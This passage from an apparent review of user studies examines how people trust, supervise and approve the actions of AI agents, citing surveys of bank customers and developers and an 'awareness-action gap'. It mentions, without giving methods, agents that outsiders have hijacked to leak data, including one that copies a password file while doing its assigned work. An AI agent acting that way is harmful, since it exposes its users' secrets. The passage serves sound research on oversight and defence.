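The 85 people who caught it began with a median trust in the agent of 5 on a seven-point scale ("slightly trust"), which fell to 2 ("distrust") by the end. A questionnaire given only at the end would have made it look as if distrust had protected them. Some of the drop may have come from the researchers' explanation of the leak, but the correlation in HAT-Lab could easily have arisen in the same way, without low trust helping anyone to notice.

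The study measured which draft people preferred, and someone who prefers an agent's draft can still delete a sentence before sending it. On the other hand, Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that participants were probably more careful because they had written their own message first.

### What users think the dangers are

People are unlikely to notice tampering if they don't know it can happen. In interviews for *PrivWeb* (2025), a privacy tool for agents that use websites, participants only partly understood what these agents did with their data. They worried mostly about data collection, including what an agent might infer about them. They judged agents partly by the companies behind them, and one participant thought people would give most weight to "the company's reputation built over time".

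A vendor's good reputation is some evidence that it won't sell its customers' data, but only weak evidence that no outsider has tampered with its agent. Someone who thinks the danger is a dishonest company will check the privacy policy rather than the agent's latest output.

More experienced users seem to think about access. *Value-Sensitive Delegation in Everyday AI Agent Use* (Ma, Yang and colleagues, 2026) studied 73,093 Reddit posts and comments by people describing their own use of OpenClaw. The researchers used a language model to label each post by the human value it concerned and the part of the agent it involved. The values clustered around conditions that users set before the agent starts work, such as what it costs, what it can access and when it has to ask. Posts usually described a value as fulfilled when they were about what the agent delivered, and as unfulfilled when they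 were about supervising it.

People who write about an agent on Reddit are probably more enthusiastic or more frustrated than most users. But their concern about what an agent can access is sensible, because limits on access work even when nobody notices an attack. For example, a mail agent without access to the payroll folder can't send the files in it to a stranger, even if its owner is busy with other work.

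The general public is warier. In April 2026, a survey of 5,026 British bank customers for *AI Consumer Research*, by Britain's financial regulator, the FCA, found that 68% were highly concerned that AI tools in financial services would lead to misuse of their data, and 63% that they could get hacked. Only 13% would give an AI real-time access to their banking data. The questions covered AI tools in general, so the answers don't show whether people understood how an outsider could take over an agent.

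Customers have no formal way to seek redress if a general-purpose AI tool gives them bad investment advice, but 41% of those who already used AI for their finances thought they did, compared with 21% of all customers. People who expect redress have less reason to check the advice themselves.

### Stated worries and actual behaviour

Li and colleagues describe an "awareness–action gap", in which people know that a task is risky but act no more safely. In their example, the medical task, participants rated the security problem as the most serious of the nine, at 4.33 out of 5, but sensed something wrong only 7.3% of the time. In the sample questionnaire, however, the question about severity itself reveals the manipulation. Someone who calls a falsified medical score serious after being told about it hasn't ignored a risk they knew about. The paper also reports that people noticed more in the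 tasks they rated as more serious, so seriousness may have made a difference.

The survey of 203 developers by Wu and colleagues provides better evidence of a gap. Between 62% and 68% were very or extremely concerned about each of five dangers, including unsafe commands, excessive permissions and leaked secrets. Yet 64% often approved at least one type of action without close review. This was true of 70% of developers who knew of a security or privacy incident or a concerning practice, and 43% of those who knew of none.

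Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and for how long each developer had used agents, to check whether heavy use explained that contrast. Developers who knew of incidents still had 2.8 times the odds of approving without close review (95% confidence interval 1.3 to 5.8). The adjustment can't fully rule out heavy use as an explanation, since two daily users may face very different numbers of prompts. Another possible explanation is that developers who tick more boxes in one part of a survey also tick more in another. But nothing in these results suggests that knowing about incidents makes people more careful with approvals.

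When asked why they step in, 65% of developers said the agent had misunderstood the task or gone in the wrong direction, and 34% said it was about to run a risky or destructive command. Only 20% said they logged or audited an agent's actions. Most developers would see no reason to intervene if a compromised agent did its assigned job well but also copied a password file.

Observed behaviour shows a similar gap. *From Preventive to Reactive* (2026) is based on interviews with 14 developers and observation of their work with AI coding assistants. Most said they didn't fully trust AI with security-sensitive code, but none mentioned security in their first instructions to the assistant, and only two caught security problems without being asked to look for them. These problems were ordinary weaknesses in code rather than signs of a compromised agent, and the developers may have cared less about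 code written for a study.

Worry and behaviour look more consistent in the British survey, where most customers were worried and few had given an AI much access. Among people who used AI for personal finance tasks, 14% gave it ongoing access to their data, accounts or software. This group makes up about 2% of all customers. Worry may keep people from connecting an agent but do little to make them watch it once they have. The survey can't test this, because it didn't follow the same people over time.

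Worry seems to affect what developers tell an agent. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, more concerned developers were more likely to take some privacy precautions, such as removing sensitive details from their instructions, but no more likely to use safeguards on the agent itself. Removing those details makes sense with a chatbot, which mostly has access only to what its user types. But an agent with access to an inbox can read sensitive details there, and so can anyone who takes control of the agent.
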